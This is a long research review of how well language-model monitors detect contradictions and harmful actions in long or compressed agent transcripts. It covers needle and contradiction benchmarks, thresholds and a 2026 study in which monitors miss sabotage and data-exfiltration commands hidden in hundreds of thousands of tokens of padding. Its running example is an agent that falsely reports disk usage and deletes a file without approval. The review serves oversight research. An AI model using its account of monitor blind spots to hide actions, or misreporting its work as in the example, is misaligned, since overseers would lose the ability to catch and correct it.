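Models seem to use more of their network when the next word is hard to predict, but the link is weak. The correlation between computation density and the model's uncertainty about the next token ranged from 0.06 to 0.28, so uncertainty accounted for at most 8% of the variation in density. Kervadec and colleagues didn't test whether denser computation leads to more mistakes or poorer recall. A model runs its whole network for every token anyway, so using more of it may have no drawback. The study shows that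 models use more of their network for some tokens than for others, but it gives no reason to think that compressed text exhausts a model's capacity.

### How far the causes have been separated

Each comparison below changes at least two of the three quantities, as the relation between load, density and length requires.

| Comparison | Facts or items | Length | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
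| Dettori and colleagues, sparse to dense | More | Same | Higher | Much worse recall |
| Chen and colleagues, padded items | Same | Longer | Lower | Little change |
| Du and colleagues, blank spaces | Same | Longer | Lower | Worse reasoning, less so in closed models |
| Liu, repeated sentence as filler | Almost the same | Longer | Lower | Little change in recall |

The number of facts seems to explain most of these results better than density does. Models did worse when they had more items to process, and spreading the same items over more text did not help. Length has a small effect on simple recall when the added text is easy to ignore, and possibly a larger one on reasoning.

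The type of fact matters too. Liu's random numbers make a much denser context than one sentence repeated thousands of times, as measured by mean surprisal, because they are so hard to predict. Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code about equally well in both contexts. Unpredictable text alone therefore doesn't prevent recall, at least when the question repeats the wording of the evidence. Dettori and colleagues' dense contexts may have been harder because they contained more plausible wrong answers, but their controls varied overall density without separating similar facts from unrelated ones.

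None of these experiments compressed a text while keeping its facts. The tests of *Telegraph English* came closest, and the stronger models lost little accuracy in them. A strong monitor will probably recall most individual facts from a well-compressed transcript. It is more likely to miss facts that the original repeated but the compressed version mentions only once, among many similar facts.

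## What long-context benchmarks measure and what they leave out

Long-context benchmarks are standard sets of tests that measure how well a model handles a long input. An operator might choose a monitor by its scores on them, and the newest models come close to 100% on some. But most of these benchmarks only require the model to find something that the question describes, so they don't test whether it can decide if there is anything to find, which a monitor has to do.

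### From one needle to thirteen tasks

The first widely used test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, hides one sentence, called the needle, in a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham. The model answers a question about that sentence. A tester can vary the length of the text and the position of the needle. The test is easy because the needle is unrelated to the surrounding essays and shares most of its words with the question.

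*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extended this test to 13 tasks in four families. In the retrieval tasks, the text can contain many needles of the same form, each giving a "magic number" for a keyword, and the model returns one or more of the numbers. The tracing task scatters statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 through the text, and the model lists every variable that equals 12345. In the aggregation tasks, the model lists the most common words in a long series. The question-answering tasks mix the paragraph that contains the answer with others from the same collection.

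Tracing comes closest to a monitor's work, such as linking the deleted file to the rule about /archive in the file-server example.

Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Almost all were nearly perfect at finding a single needle. All had claimed context lengths of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half met the researchers' standard at that length. The standard was low, since models only had to match the average score of Llama2-7B, a small model, at 4,000 tokens.

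### Tests without easy padding

Earlier long-context tests padded the text with essays or repeated sentences, which a model can distinguish from the evidence and ignore. Later tests use padding that resembles the evidence, or ask questions that can't be answered without most of the text.

*NeedleBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has an easy version, with sparse tasks that hide a few key facts in irrelevant text, and a hard version with a dense task called the Ancestral Trace Challenge. The dense task spreads relevant family relationships through the whole text, and the model has to trace a person's ancestors. *RELIC*, the artificial-grammar test from the previous section, similarly requires a model to search among rules that all look alike.

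In *Logic Haystacks* (2025), Sileo built texts of up to 2,048 simple sentences, about 25,000 tokens, and asked models which sentences contradict a given hypothesis. For example, "Everyone who is happy is rich" and "Mary is happy" together contradict "Mary is not rich". Sileo used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to confirm that the contradiction depends on exactly those sentences. In *MMReD* (2026), Kurkin, Shirokikh and colleagues gave models a series of up to 128 observations, as text or images. Some of the 24 tasks concern a single observation, and others require finding a pattern across all of them.

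| Test | The model is given | It must return | What can vary separately | What cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | Filler with planted facts, linked variables or repeated words | The requested numbers, names or words | Length, position, number of links | Density, which rises only with added facts |
| NeedleBench, sparse | A few key facts in irrelevant text | An answer based on those facts | Length, position | Density, which falls as filler is added |
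| NeedleBench, dense | Family relationships | The ancestor in question | Number of relationships | Length, which grows with the relationships |
| RELIC | A grammar and a string | Yes or no | Grammar size, string length | Density, which is always high |
| Logic Haystacks | Numbered sentences and a hypothesis | The numbers of the contradicting sentences | Length, number of sentences needed, type of filler | Position, which is left to chance |
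| MMReD | Up to 128 observations | One exact answer | Position, number of observations needed | Length, which grows with the facts |

None of these tests gives a model the same facts in fewer words, so none measures the effect of compression. Neither does *LongIns*, the exam test from the previous section.

The tests show how much the type of filler matters. The models in Logic Haystacks, all from 2024, were nearly perfect on needle tests of at least 32,000 tokens, but none scored above 20% when the answer depended on two sentences in a text of 1,024 sentences. The wrong sentences they chose usually shared words with the hypothesis without contradicting it. Using essays as filler made the task easier and hid differences between the models.

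Models can also fail by stopping too soon. In NeedleBench's dense task, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 often ended their reasoning early, although the text contained what they needed. In RELIC, models wrote more reasoning as strings got longer, up to a point. Past that point they wrote less, and the GPT-4.1 models switched from applying the grammar to guessing from features such as the string's length. A monitor that did this on a long transcript would still return a verdict, and someone who saw only the verdict couldn't tell how little the monitor had checked.

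Tasks that involve the whole text were the hardest. In MMReD, even leading reasoning models scored 0% on some tasks with 128 observations. According to a short summary by Kurkin and colleagues, an observation's position had little effect on tasks about that observation alone, so the models weren't just overlooking the middle of the text.

### Distractors and scattered evidence

By 2025, researchers were studying distractors, which are statements that resemble the answer but don't answer the question. Chroma, a company that makes search tools for AI applications, tested 18 models in *Context Rot* (2025). In one test, the models had to find the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, which was to write every week. A distractor gave a college professor's advice to write every day. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the drop grew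 with the length of the text.

When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to say they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. If this pattern holds in monitoring, the Claude models would tend to miss inconsistencies and the GPT models would tend to raise false alarms.

An agent's own mistakes can act as distractors. *Haystack Engineering* (2025) found that errors in a model's earlier output led to further errors, even in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent's false report that the disk was 80% full at the start could mislead a monitor in this way.

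In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) studied how the location of evidence and the wording of the prompt affect whether a model reports it. They planted invented facts in Balzac's novels and questioned four models. One prompt asked for the most reasonable answer, and another added a warning not to make anything up.

The warning made one model deny facts that were in the text. With its 272,000-token context window full, ChatGPT-5-mini reproduced 89% of the planted facts under the ordinary prompt and 72% under the warning. Its accuracy on inferences fell from 88% to 68%, while its faithfulness score, which is 100% for a model that invents nothing, rose from 73% to 90%. The warning changed the other three models' accuracy by at most two percentage points.

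This looks like a change of criterion. If we treat the shortfall in faithfulness as a false alarm rate, ChatGPT-5-mini's *d′* stays almost the same, at 1.84 without the warning and 1.86 with it, while *c* rises from −0.31 to 0.35. The calculation is rough because the shortfall isn't exactly a false alarm rate. But it suggests that telling a monitor to report only well-supported violations could make it miss real ones without making it better at telling real violations from false ones.

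Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also conclude that models fail when evidence is dispersed, but their most striking result suggests that position matters instead. ChatGPT-5-mini answered all ten questions correctly when the facts were mostly near the beginning and end of the text, and none when they were clustered around the middle. Dispersion can't explain that failure, because clustered facts are less dispersed. The comparison also relies on a single quiz for each arrangement. Claude-4.5-haiku's results support their view more, since it got at most 20% of the inferences right when the facts were at the two ends, but it got only 48% right at full length even when all the facts were in one paragraph.

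The researchers made the shorter contexts by summarising the novels, so those contexts were probably denser. ChatGPT-5-mini and Claude-4.5-haiku still did better on average across all lengths than with a full context window, so for these models any harm from the added density was smaller than the benefit of the shorter text.

### Scores of current models

Many of these results are for models that are now old. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports scores on the MRCR test, in which a model reads a long conversation containing several similar requests and has to reproduce the response to a particular one, such as the third. With eight similar requests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to 1 million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8% in the same ranges.

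Anthropic has reported results on GraphWalks, a test in which the model reads a list of links between random strings. In one task, the model starts at one string and follows the links outward for several steps. In another, called Parents, it only has to list the strings that link directly to a given one. The model loses points for omitting a correct string or including a wrong one. According to the website Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 for following links in inputs of 256,000 tokens. At 1 million tokens, it scored 79.4 for following links and 97.5 on Parents.

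The two scores at 1 million tokens come from inputs of about the same length and density, so the 18-point gap is probably due to the number of links the model has to follow. GraphWalks also makes it less likely that density alone prevents recall in the best models, because Mythos 5 found almost all the direct links even though nearly every line is a separate fact written in unpredictable characters.

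The single-needle test is saturated, meaning good models all score near the maximum, so it no longer separates them. GPT-6 Astra also saturates the eight-needle version of MRCR up to 512,000 tokens and nearly saturates it up to 1 million. RULER's retrieval tasks are shorter and no harder, so they are probably saturated too.

OpenAI's announcement gives no scores for NeedleBench, RELIC, Logic Haystacks or MMReD. The low scores on those tests shouldn't be read as limits of current models. For example, an agent that can run code could solve RELIC by writing a short parser, and could pass the sentences of Logic Haystacks to a theorem prover. A monitor can't do the same with an ordinary transcript unless it first translates the text into formal statements, and it could lose a fact in doing so.

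### Why a high score does not settle monitoring

Benchmark questions usually specify what to look for. In the file-server example, such a question would be "Was ledger_2019.db in /archive?" A monitor gets a much vaguer question, such as whether the agent broke any rule, and has to work out which file and folder matter.

In one version of Logic Haystacks, Sileo moved the hypothesis from the prompt to a random place in the text and asked the model to find the lines that contradict each other. The model no longer had a given statement to compare every line with, so any line could be part of the contradiction. This was much harder than when the prompt contained the hypothesis, and it remained hard even with essays as padding.

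In most benchmarks, every text also contains something to find. Sileo used only texts with a contradiction and told the model how many lines to return. Hsieh and colleagues wrote the opening words of each answer for the model, partly to keep it from declining to answer. They then checked only whether the output contained the right items, so adding wrong ones did not lower the model's score.

A guarantee that a transcript contains exactly one bad line makes that line easier to find. In a simplified example, suppose a transcript has 1,000 lines, and the model's evidence that a line is bad follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 for harmless lines and 5 for the bad line. A model that knows there is exactly one bad line can pick the line with the most evidence, and it will be right 95% of the time.

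A monitor that also reads clean transcripts needs a threshold. To flag no more than 1% of them, it needs a threshold *k* that all 1,000 harmless lines stay below 99% of the time:

$$\Phi(k)^{1000} = 0.99$$

This gives *k* ≈ 4.26, and the bad line exceeds it with probability Φ(5 − 4.26), or 77%. If the operator accepts false alarms on only 0.1% of clean transcripts, the hit rate drops to 60%. A model with a benchmark score of 95% could therefore miss 23% to 40% of the violations with no loss of ability.

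A violation can also depend on something missing from the transcript. The operator allowed deletions from /archive only with approval from the records office, so a monitor has to notice that no approval came. A needle test can't measure this, because there is no sentence to find. Chroma describes a benchmark for missing text, *AbsenceBench*, on which models also did worse as the input grew. In that benchmark, however, the model is given the text to look for.

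Unlike the other tests, *RELIC* includes strings that the grammar cannot produce, and it scores models on both accepting valid strings and rejecting invalid ones. The best model, o3, reached a balanced accuracy of 70.4%, where chance is 50%. GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored almost the same, 53.9% and 54.1%, but GPT-4.1 rejected most strings at every length, while GPT-4.1-nano accepted nearly all of the longest ones. On a test with only valid strings, GPT-4.1-nano would have looked almost perfect at those longest lengths.

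Even so, RELIC specifies exactly which string to check. The version of Logic Haystacks with the hidden hypothesis doesn't specify a target, but it contains no clean texts. A monitor has to work without a specified target and also recognize when a text is clean.

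## How well language models detect contradictions within and between documents

Tests of contradiction detection resemble a monitor's job more than needle tests do. Most include some documents with no contradictions, and the model usually has to find two conflicting statements without being told what either one says. The texts are news articles, stories and official rules rather than agents' transcripts, so the results concern language models in general.

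### How the number of comparisons grows

A text with *n* statements contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of statements. A transcript with 200 statements has 19,900 pairs, and one with 600 has 179,700. Tripling the number of statements in a transcript of fixed length therefore gives the monitor about nine times as many pairs that could conflict. Compressing the 200-statement transcript without adding or removing statements leaves the count at 19,900, because the number of pairs depends on the number of statements, not the number of tokens.

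A model doesn't need to check every pair, since most pairs of statements are unrelated. Suppose the 200 statements describe 20 files, with ten statements about each. Only 900 pairs concern the same file. If the extra 400 statements describe 40 new files, with ten about each, that number triples to 2,700, just as the number of statements triples. If they all describe the original 20 files, it rises to 8,700, almost ten times as many. Adding facts should therefore make contradictions much harder to find when the facts concern the same few things.

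Grouping statements by subject can also cause a reader to miss a conflict. In the file-server example, the rule about /archive doesn't mention ledger_2019.db, so a reader who compares only statements about that file won't compare the deletion with the rule.

A transformer's attention scores show how relevant earlier tokens are, not whether two statements can both be true. Only experiments can show how often a model that attends to two conflicting statements also detects the contradiction.

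### Contradictions planted in ordinary documents

Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023), in *CONTRADOC*, built the test that most later work refers to. They had GPT-4 rewrite a statement from a news article, story or Wikipedia page so that it contradicted the original, and then put the new version into the document. People checked the results. The set has 449 documents with a contradiction and 442 without, all between 100 and 2,200 tokens long. GPT-4's results depended heavily on how the researchers asked:

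| Task for GPT-4 | Contradictory documents | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 8% flagged | 0.2% flagged |
| Answer yes or no, and quote the evidence for a yes | 38% flagged | 5.5% flagged |
| Pick five suspicious sentences, knowing that there is a contradiction | 70% found | Not included |

GPT-4's sensitivity, its ability to tell contradictory documents from clean ones, was about the same in both yes-or-no tasks (*d′* ≈ 1.3). The *d′* for the first task is rough because it rests on about one false alarm. Asking for quotes made GPT-4 more likely to flag a document, lowering its threshold *c* from 2.1 to 0.9. With a neutral threshold and the same sensitivity, it would have flagged 74% of the contradictory documents and 26% of the clean ones.

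When LLaMAv2, a weaker model, had to quote evidence, it flagged 95% of the contradictory documents and 98% of the documents without contradictions. It quoted the right sentence for only 14.5% of the contradictory documents it flagged.

Document length made no clear difference. In the task with five picks, GPT-4 found 64% of the contradictions in documents of up to 500 tokens and 68% in those of more than 1,500. But these documents are short compared with transcripts, and the model was told that each one contained a contradiction.

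### Longer stories and technical papers

Length did affect how well models detected contradictions in stories. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) tested whether models notice plot holes. To create a plot hole, the researchers took a fact from a story's first act, had a model rewrite the whole story as if that fact were false, and joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts. After people had checked the results, the set contained 207 stories with a plot hole and 207 without, averaging 731 words.

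Detection got worse as the stories got longer. In a second set of 200 stories, averaging 2,703 words, almost all models were close to chance at deciding whether a story had a plot hole. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini did about as well with a larger reasoning budget as with a smaller one, and sometimes worse.

The results may differ from ContraDoc's because the models here had to decide whether anything was wrong. The stories were also longer, and spotting a plot hole often requires inferring what a character could have known or done. Longer stories also contain more facts, so either length or information load could explain the decline. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do much better.

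Ahuja and colleagues had language models summarise stories and then ran their best plot-hole detector on the summaries. It flagged plot holes over 50% more often in the summaries than in the human-written originals. They take this as a sign that models introduce plot holes when they summarise. Some of the extra flags could also be false alarms, if a summary leaves out the sentence that explains an odd event.

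*PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collected 384 real inconsistencies from 353 machine-learning papers, which averaged 16 pages. Mismatches between a figure and the text were among the most common. In its identification task, the model picks the correct description of an inconsistency from four options, so the question already reveals that something is wrong. This makes the task less like monitoring than ContraDoc's, although the material is more realistic.

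### Flagging a document without finding the fault

A model can flag a contradictory document for the wrong reason. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when GPT-4o reads the ContraDoc documents. With a direct prompt, GPT-4o flagged 76% of the contradictory documents but quoted the planted sentence in only 54%. It also flagged 40% of the clean documents, so some of its apparent hits were probably false alarms about another sentence.

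Tan and colleagues then joined contradictory documents in pairs, which doubled the average length to 76 sentences and gave each text two planted contradictions. GPT-4o flagged 88% of the joined documents but never quoted both contradictions. On average it quoted 35% of the planted sentences, so it must have found exactly one contradiction in about 70% of the documents. If it had searched each half as well as it searched single documents, it would have found at least one in about 78%. It therefore searched the longer text somewhat less well, but most of the loss came from stopping after one contradiction. It quoted only about two sentences per document, enough for a single conflicting pair.

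To get past this, the researchers repeatedly deleted the quoted sentences from the document and asked again until the model found nothing more. GPT-4o then quoted both faults in 35% of the joined documents, but its list grew to almost eight sentences. When another call to the model shortened the list without seeing the document, the share of lists containing both faults fell to 5–11%, depending on the instructions. An operator who uses a monitor's quotes to decide what to investigate could easily miss a second violation in the same transcript.

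GPT-4o was better at separating contradictory documents from clean ones when asked to review its own answer. On single documents, its hit rate fell from 76% to 67%, but its false alarm rate fell from 40% to 14%, which raised *d′* from 1.0 to 1.5. The same instruction lowered LLaMA3.2-90B's *d′* from 1.0 to 0.6, so it is not a safe default for weaker models.

### Choosing one side of a contradiction

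Models often answer a question from a contradictory text as if there were no contradiction. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, put three incompatible answers to the same question into Wikipedia text of up to 5,000 words. One question was about the capital of Xaltruvia, an invented country, and the text gave Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith as answers. The prompt didn't mention contradictions.

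Across ten models, 83% of the replies named a single answer, about 14% mentioned more than one, and 3% declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. In a trial with 50 texts, however, the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently detected the contradiction and usually refused to pick an answer, so this failure may be less common in strong models.

Kurfalı (2026) later named this failure conflict blindness and distinguished it from hallucination. A hallucinated answer has no support in the text, whereas in conflict blindness the text supports the answer and the model ignores equally good evidence against it. Ordinary fact-checking encourages the same habit. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that fact-checking tests typically assume the sources agree, so one supporting or refuting passage is enough. A monitor that stops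 at the first line supporting an agent's report will miss a later line that contradicts it.

A single answer doesn't show whether the model missed the conflict or noticed it but didn't report it. The follow-up study *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) helps to separate the two. Its prompt told the models to answer with only a full name, which left no room to mention a conflict. When the researchers removed that instruction in some settings, the models reported more conflicts, so the format had suppressed some of them, but a large majority still went unreported. Text length also mattered. In texts of about 1,000 words, almost every reply gave one of the two answers, while in texts of about 25,000 words some models more often gave neither, because they had begun to miss the conflicting statements themselves.

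Models tend to favour the side of a contradiction that is repeated more often. In Kurfalı and Östling's experiment, stating an answer five times instead of once raised the odds that a model favoured it by a factor of 2 to 63, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-32B sometimes identified the conflict and gave a reason for its choice, but in one case it preferred the latest statement and in another the most repeated one. If monitors share this bias and an agent repeats in every progress report that the disk was 80% full at the start, a monitor could accept that figure over the 94% given in a single log line.

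### Selecting pairs before judging them

A program can first select the pairs that might conflict and have a language model judge only those. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to organisations' rules. One of its collections holds 1,755 clauses from a local government's personnel policies, which make about 1.5 million pairs. The researchers planted 100 contradictions in it. The system then works in four steps:

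1. A language model adds a sentence to each clause that explains what the clause does and whom it covers.
2. A search program finds the 25 clauses most similar to each one, which leaves about 31,000 pairs, or 2% of the total. To find clauses that disagree, it also searches with an invented clause that says the opposite.
3. A small model, GPT-5 mini, screens those pairs and keeps 490 that could be contradictions, including 92 of the 100 planted ones.
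4. A stronger model judges each remaining pair together with the five clauses before and after each side.

With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the system found 76 of the planted contradictions and raised five false alarms. When GPT-5.1 was given only the two clauses, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms, often because an exception in a neighbouring clause resolved the conflict. Both false alarm counts leave out extra pairs that involved a planted clause, so a user would see more false alarms than these.

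Other models, given a whole policy document and asked for its internal contradictions, found over 90% of them but raised seven to eight false alarms for every real one. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) found a different failure with real contradictions in a model specification, a document that sets out how an AI model should behave. Neither a directly prompted model nor an agent with access to the full specification found any inconsistency that held up. A model that received smaller groups of related rules and reported conflicts directly made 221 reports, of which three held up. Here too, models often reported a conflict between two passages and missed a nearby exception that resolved it.

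CLASH selects the 25 nearest neighbours of each clause, so the number of candidate pairs grows in proportion to the number of clauses, not the number of possible pairs. In a collection with many similar clauses, a clause that contradicts another may not be among its 25 nearest neighbours.

Adding a clarifying sentence to each clause makes the text longer and more redundant, the opposite of compression. For example, "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could refer to leave, overtime or purchases, and the added sentence specifies which. In a university's regulations, the search found a matching clause among the first 20 results for 98% of contradictions, up from 74% without the added sentences. In the local government's policies, the share barely changed, from 80% to 81%. The test used a search program, not a model that reads the whole text, but it shows that words which add little new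 information can help connect two statements.

The system also found five contradictions that nobody had planted. In one, a university regulation requires employees to be in pay status to receive any pay increase, but also guarantees employees returning from unpaid leave the increases they missed.

### Distance and document boundaries

Contradictions between distant statements are not consistently harder for models to detect. In the ContraDoc task that allows five picks, GPT-4 found 89% of contradictions between statements more than four sentences apart, 63% of those between closer sentences, and 51% of those within a single sentence. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that the type of contradiction explains the pattern, because GPT-4 found 88% of contradictions about numbers but 50% of those about emotions, and the types were unevenly distributed across distances.

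In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) studied how well models detect contradictions in sets of documents that a search system retrieves for a model to use in its answer. They varied the type of contradiction, the importance of the contradicted statement, the length of the conflicting evidence, and the distance between the conflicting documents. Distance made little difference. The type of contradiction mattered much more, and models caught conflicts between two documents more easily than conflicts within one. The study also included conflicts that arise only in light of a third document, which resemble the file-server violation.

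Other work found that contradictions between documents were harder to detect than those within a document. In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) planted contradictions in 50 invented legal documents and compared several detectors on pairs of passages. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 75% within documents and 47% between them. F1 also depends on the share of pairs that are contradictory, which was 38% within documents and 17% between them. GPT-4o's hit rate was higher between documents (88%, against 76% within them), but so was its false alarm rate (38%, against 16%). These rates give a *d′* of 1.7 within documents and 1.5 between them, so the main difference was that GPT-4o flagged pairs more readily between documents. A detector that combined GPT-4o with a smaller classifier had a larger drop in *d′*, from 2.8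 within documents to 2.1 between them.

CLASH also did worse across documents. In the local government's policies, its judges confirmed 82–94% of the contradictions within a policy and 55–59% of those between policies. The planted clauses in other policies used different vocabulary, and a judge also has to work out whether two policies apply to the same people. Distance in the text can't explain why a judge rejects a pair, because the judge gets both clauses in one short prompt. Document boundaries seem to matter because they make it less clear that two statements are about the same thing. The same problem could occur within a few lines of a transcript that calls one file by several names.

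### Comparison with human readers

People did somewhat worse than GPT-4 on a sample of 150 ContraDoc documents. They flagged 36% of the contradictory documents and 13% of the clean ones, compared with 40% and 9% for GPT-4. Human reviewers of the LegalWiz documents noticed only 43% of the planted contradictions.

The four steps of human detection (representing both statements, bringing them together, comparing them and reporting the conflict) help show where the models fail. CLASH separates the second and third steps, using a search to bring clauses together and a judge to compare them. With GPT-5.1, it missed 24 planted contradictions in the local government's policies. Eight never reached the judge, and the judge rejected the other 16. GPT-5.1 usually rejected a pair on the grounds that the two clauses governed different situations. Baker and Anderson's students explained away confusing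 passages in much the same way.

ContraDoc suggests a similar weakness in comparing statements. When the researchers gave GPT-4 one of the contradictory sentences and asked for the other, it succeeded 77% of the time, seven percentage points more often than when it had five picks without this hint. If its main difficulty had been bringing the two statements together, the hint should have helped more, although having five picks made the task without the hint easier.

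GPT-4 also resembled Frick and Schüler's readers in its high threshold for flagging contradictions. But just asking it for quotes lowered that threshold, so the hit rate from one prompt doesn't measure what a model can detect.

Kintsch and van Dijk's model of human readers, which assumes a small memory buffer, fits the results on distance less well. At the lengths in these tests, models seem to have more trouble recognising that two statements conflict than remembering them. This may change as texts get longer, since some models gave neither answer on the 25,000-word texts.

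## How often monitors miss harmful actions in long transcripts

Coding agents, which write and run software, often produce transcripts of more than 500,000 tokens. The longest texts in the contradiction tests are short by comparison, and earlier tests of monitors rarely used transcripts above 100,000 tokens. In May 2026, Martin and Roger tested monitors on transcripts as long as those of coding agents in *Classifier Context Rot*. Unlike most of the evidence so far, theirs comes from tests of monitors themselves.

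### Harmless work around a harmful action

Martin and Roger built two tests, both padded with real, clean sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the easier test, they added an obviously harmful command to one of the agent's actions in a clean session, which either sent user data to an outside address or ran code from an outside source. The harder test used transcripts from a set called MonitorBench, in which an agent deliberately weakens a computer's security less conspicuously. They added clean sessions before these transcripts and sometimes after them too.

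The monitors were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at several reasoning settings. Their prompt resembled the one Anthropic uses to review transcripts automatically after the agent has acted. It listed kinds of harm to flag, such as sabotage and deception, described legitimate activities not to flag, and required a verdict of true or false on the first line of the answer. A monitor that does no reasoning before it answers therefore has to give its verdict immediately after reading the transcript. Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt's wording for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

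When the subtle actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, the models missed them 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. The obvious commands were also much harder to detect in long transcripts, and no monitor caught all of them.

The multiples can mislead because they depend on how often each monitor missed harmful actions to begin with. A miss rate cannot exceed 100%, so it can rise 30-fold only if it started at 3.3% or less. Suppose one monitor's miss rate rises from 2% to 60%, and another's from 30% to 60%. The first increase is 30-fold and the second is twofold, but the two monitors are equally unreliable on long transcripts. The range is good evidence that all three models got worse, but it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

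### Position and reasoning

Position affected detection in both tests. Monitors missed the obvious commands most often in the middle of a transcript, especially when they did not reason first. In the harder test, a monitor without reasoning caught 5% of harmful transcripts when 500,000 tokens came before them and 100,000 came after. If that monitor still flagged 2% of clean transcripts, its *d′* was only about 0.4, and some of its few hits may have been triggered by something harmless. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which lets it reason before answering, also got worse but declined far less.

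Text after an action seems to affect detection separately from text before it. Even after a long lead-in, monitors could recognise an obvious command if the transcript stopped immediately after it. When the transcript continued, the same command apparently had too little influence on the verdict. For subtle actions, padding before the action was enough to increase misses. Subtle actions may need more interpretation, which would fit Du and colleagues' finding that length can hurt reasoning even when a model can still recite the evidence.

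More reasoning usually helped, but Opus 4.6 did not use a larger reasoning budget, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from one when the padding came before a subtle action. A higher setting allows more reasoning but does not guarantee it, so an operator who pays for one should check how many tokens the monitor spends on reasoning.

### Reminders, repeated checks and fine-tuning

After every tool call (each point where the agent ran a command or used another program), Martin and Roger inserted a reminder to look for harmful actions. This helped the monitor catch the obvious commands, but not the subtle actions when there were 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. A reminder repeats what to look for but doesn't explain why an action that looks like routine maintenance is dangerous.

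Another remedy is to run the monitor several times as the transcript grows. Each check includes the whole transcript so far, so it keeps the original instructions, which can be lost if the transcript is split into separate pieces. More frequent checks improved detection because the monitor could check the harmful action while it was still recent.

The cost rises quickly. Take a transcript with 400 actions of 2,000 tokens each. A check after every action means reading 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, and so on up to 800,000:

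$$2{,}000 \times \frac{400 \times 401}{2} \approx 160 \text{ million tokens}$$

That is 200 times the length of the transcript. Checking after every twentieth action takes 8.4 million tokens, about ten times the length, and no action is more than 38,000 tokens old when the monitor first sees it. Storing the model's work on the earlier text can reduce the price. But each additional check can raise a false alarm, so an operator has to measure the false alarm rate of the whole series of checks.

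Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, gave mixed results. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on texts of up to 65,000 tokens, using two kinds of material:

| Training material | Obvious commands | Subtle actions after padding |
|---|---|---|
| Real transcripts with an artificial one-line attack | Large improvement | No statistically significant improvement |
| Artificial company logs with a policy on who needs approval for what | Small improvement | Worse |

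The second kind resembles the file-server example, since the model has to compare log entries with a rule about approval. That skill mostly did not carry over to monitoring, even when the logs were more varied. The first kind may have only taught the model to notice commands that look out of place. Martin and Roger still take the gains from the first kind as a sign that models can classify long texts better than they do with ordinary prompts. GPT-4.1 is an older model, and its training texts were less than a tenth as long as the longest test transcripts, so there is plenty of room to improve the training.

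### What the padding changed

Adding 800,000 tokens of other sessions lengthens the transcript, increases the number of actions, and makes the monitor read about other tasks that may be unrelated to the one containing the harm. Martin and Roger did not control density. Since the padding was also made of agent sessions, density may have stayed roughly the same while length and information load grew many times.

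The experiment therefore can't show how many of the extra misses compression would prevent, since a compressed transcript is shorter but can contain just as many actions. More actions can increase misses even if the monitor recognises each one as well as before, because it needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms rare. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier example of one bad line among 1,000, but with false alarms allowed on 2% of clean transcripts, the monitor misses 4% of harmful actions when there are 40 harmless ones and 14% when there are 440. So keeping false alarms rare could explain a doubling or tripling of misses in a longer transcript. A 30-fold increase is much harder to explain this way. Even if the harmful action stands out more, with a mean of 6 instead of 5, misses rise less than sixfold, from 0.3% to 1.8%.

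Because false alarms were measured only roughly, it is also unclear whether monitors become worse at telling harmful transcripts from clean ones or only more reluctant to flag them. For example, a monitor might catch 90% of harmful actions in short transcripts, with a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 50% in long ones. If the false-alarm rate stays at 2%, *d′*, which measures how well the monitor separates harmful from clean transcripts, has dropped from 3.3 to 2.1. If the rate has fallen to 0.04%, *d′* is unchanged and the monitor has only become more reluctant to flag. Both rates satisfy a 2% limit, so checking against that limit can't distinguish the two cases. About 150 long, clean transcripts with no alarms would be enough to reject a rate of 2% at the usual 5% significance level, although a precise estimate would take many more. The false-alarm rate could also have risen, since *Paranoid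 Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found that clean and bad sessions received increasingly similar suspicion scores as transcripts grew.

Martin and Roger compared each model's performance across transcript lengths, using the same prompt each time, and consider those comparisons more reliable than comparisons between models. They tested only harmful actions confined to a short stretch of the transcript. Sabotage that emerges from several distant steps could be harder to catch. An inconsistency such as the deletion from /archive could also be harder to catch than an obviously harmful command, because a monitor has to connect three lines to notice it.

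### Comparing two long sessions

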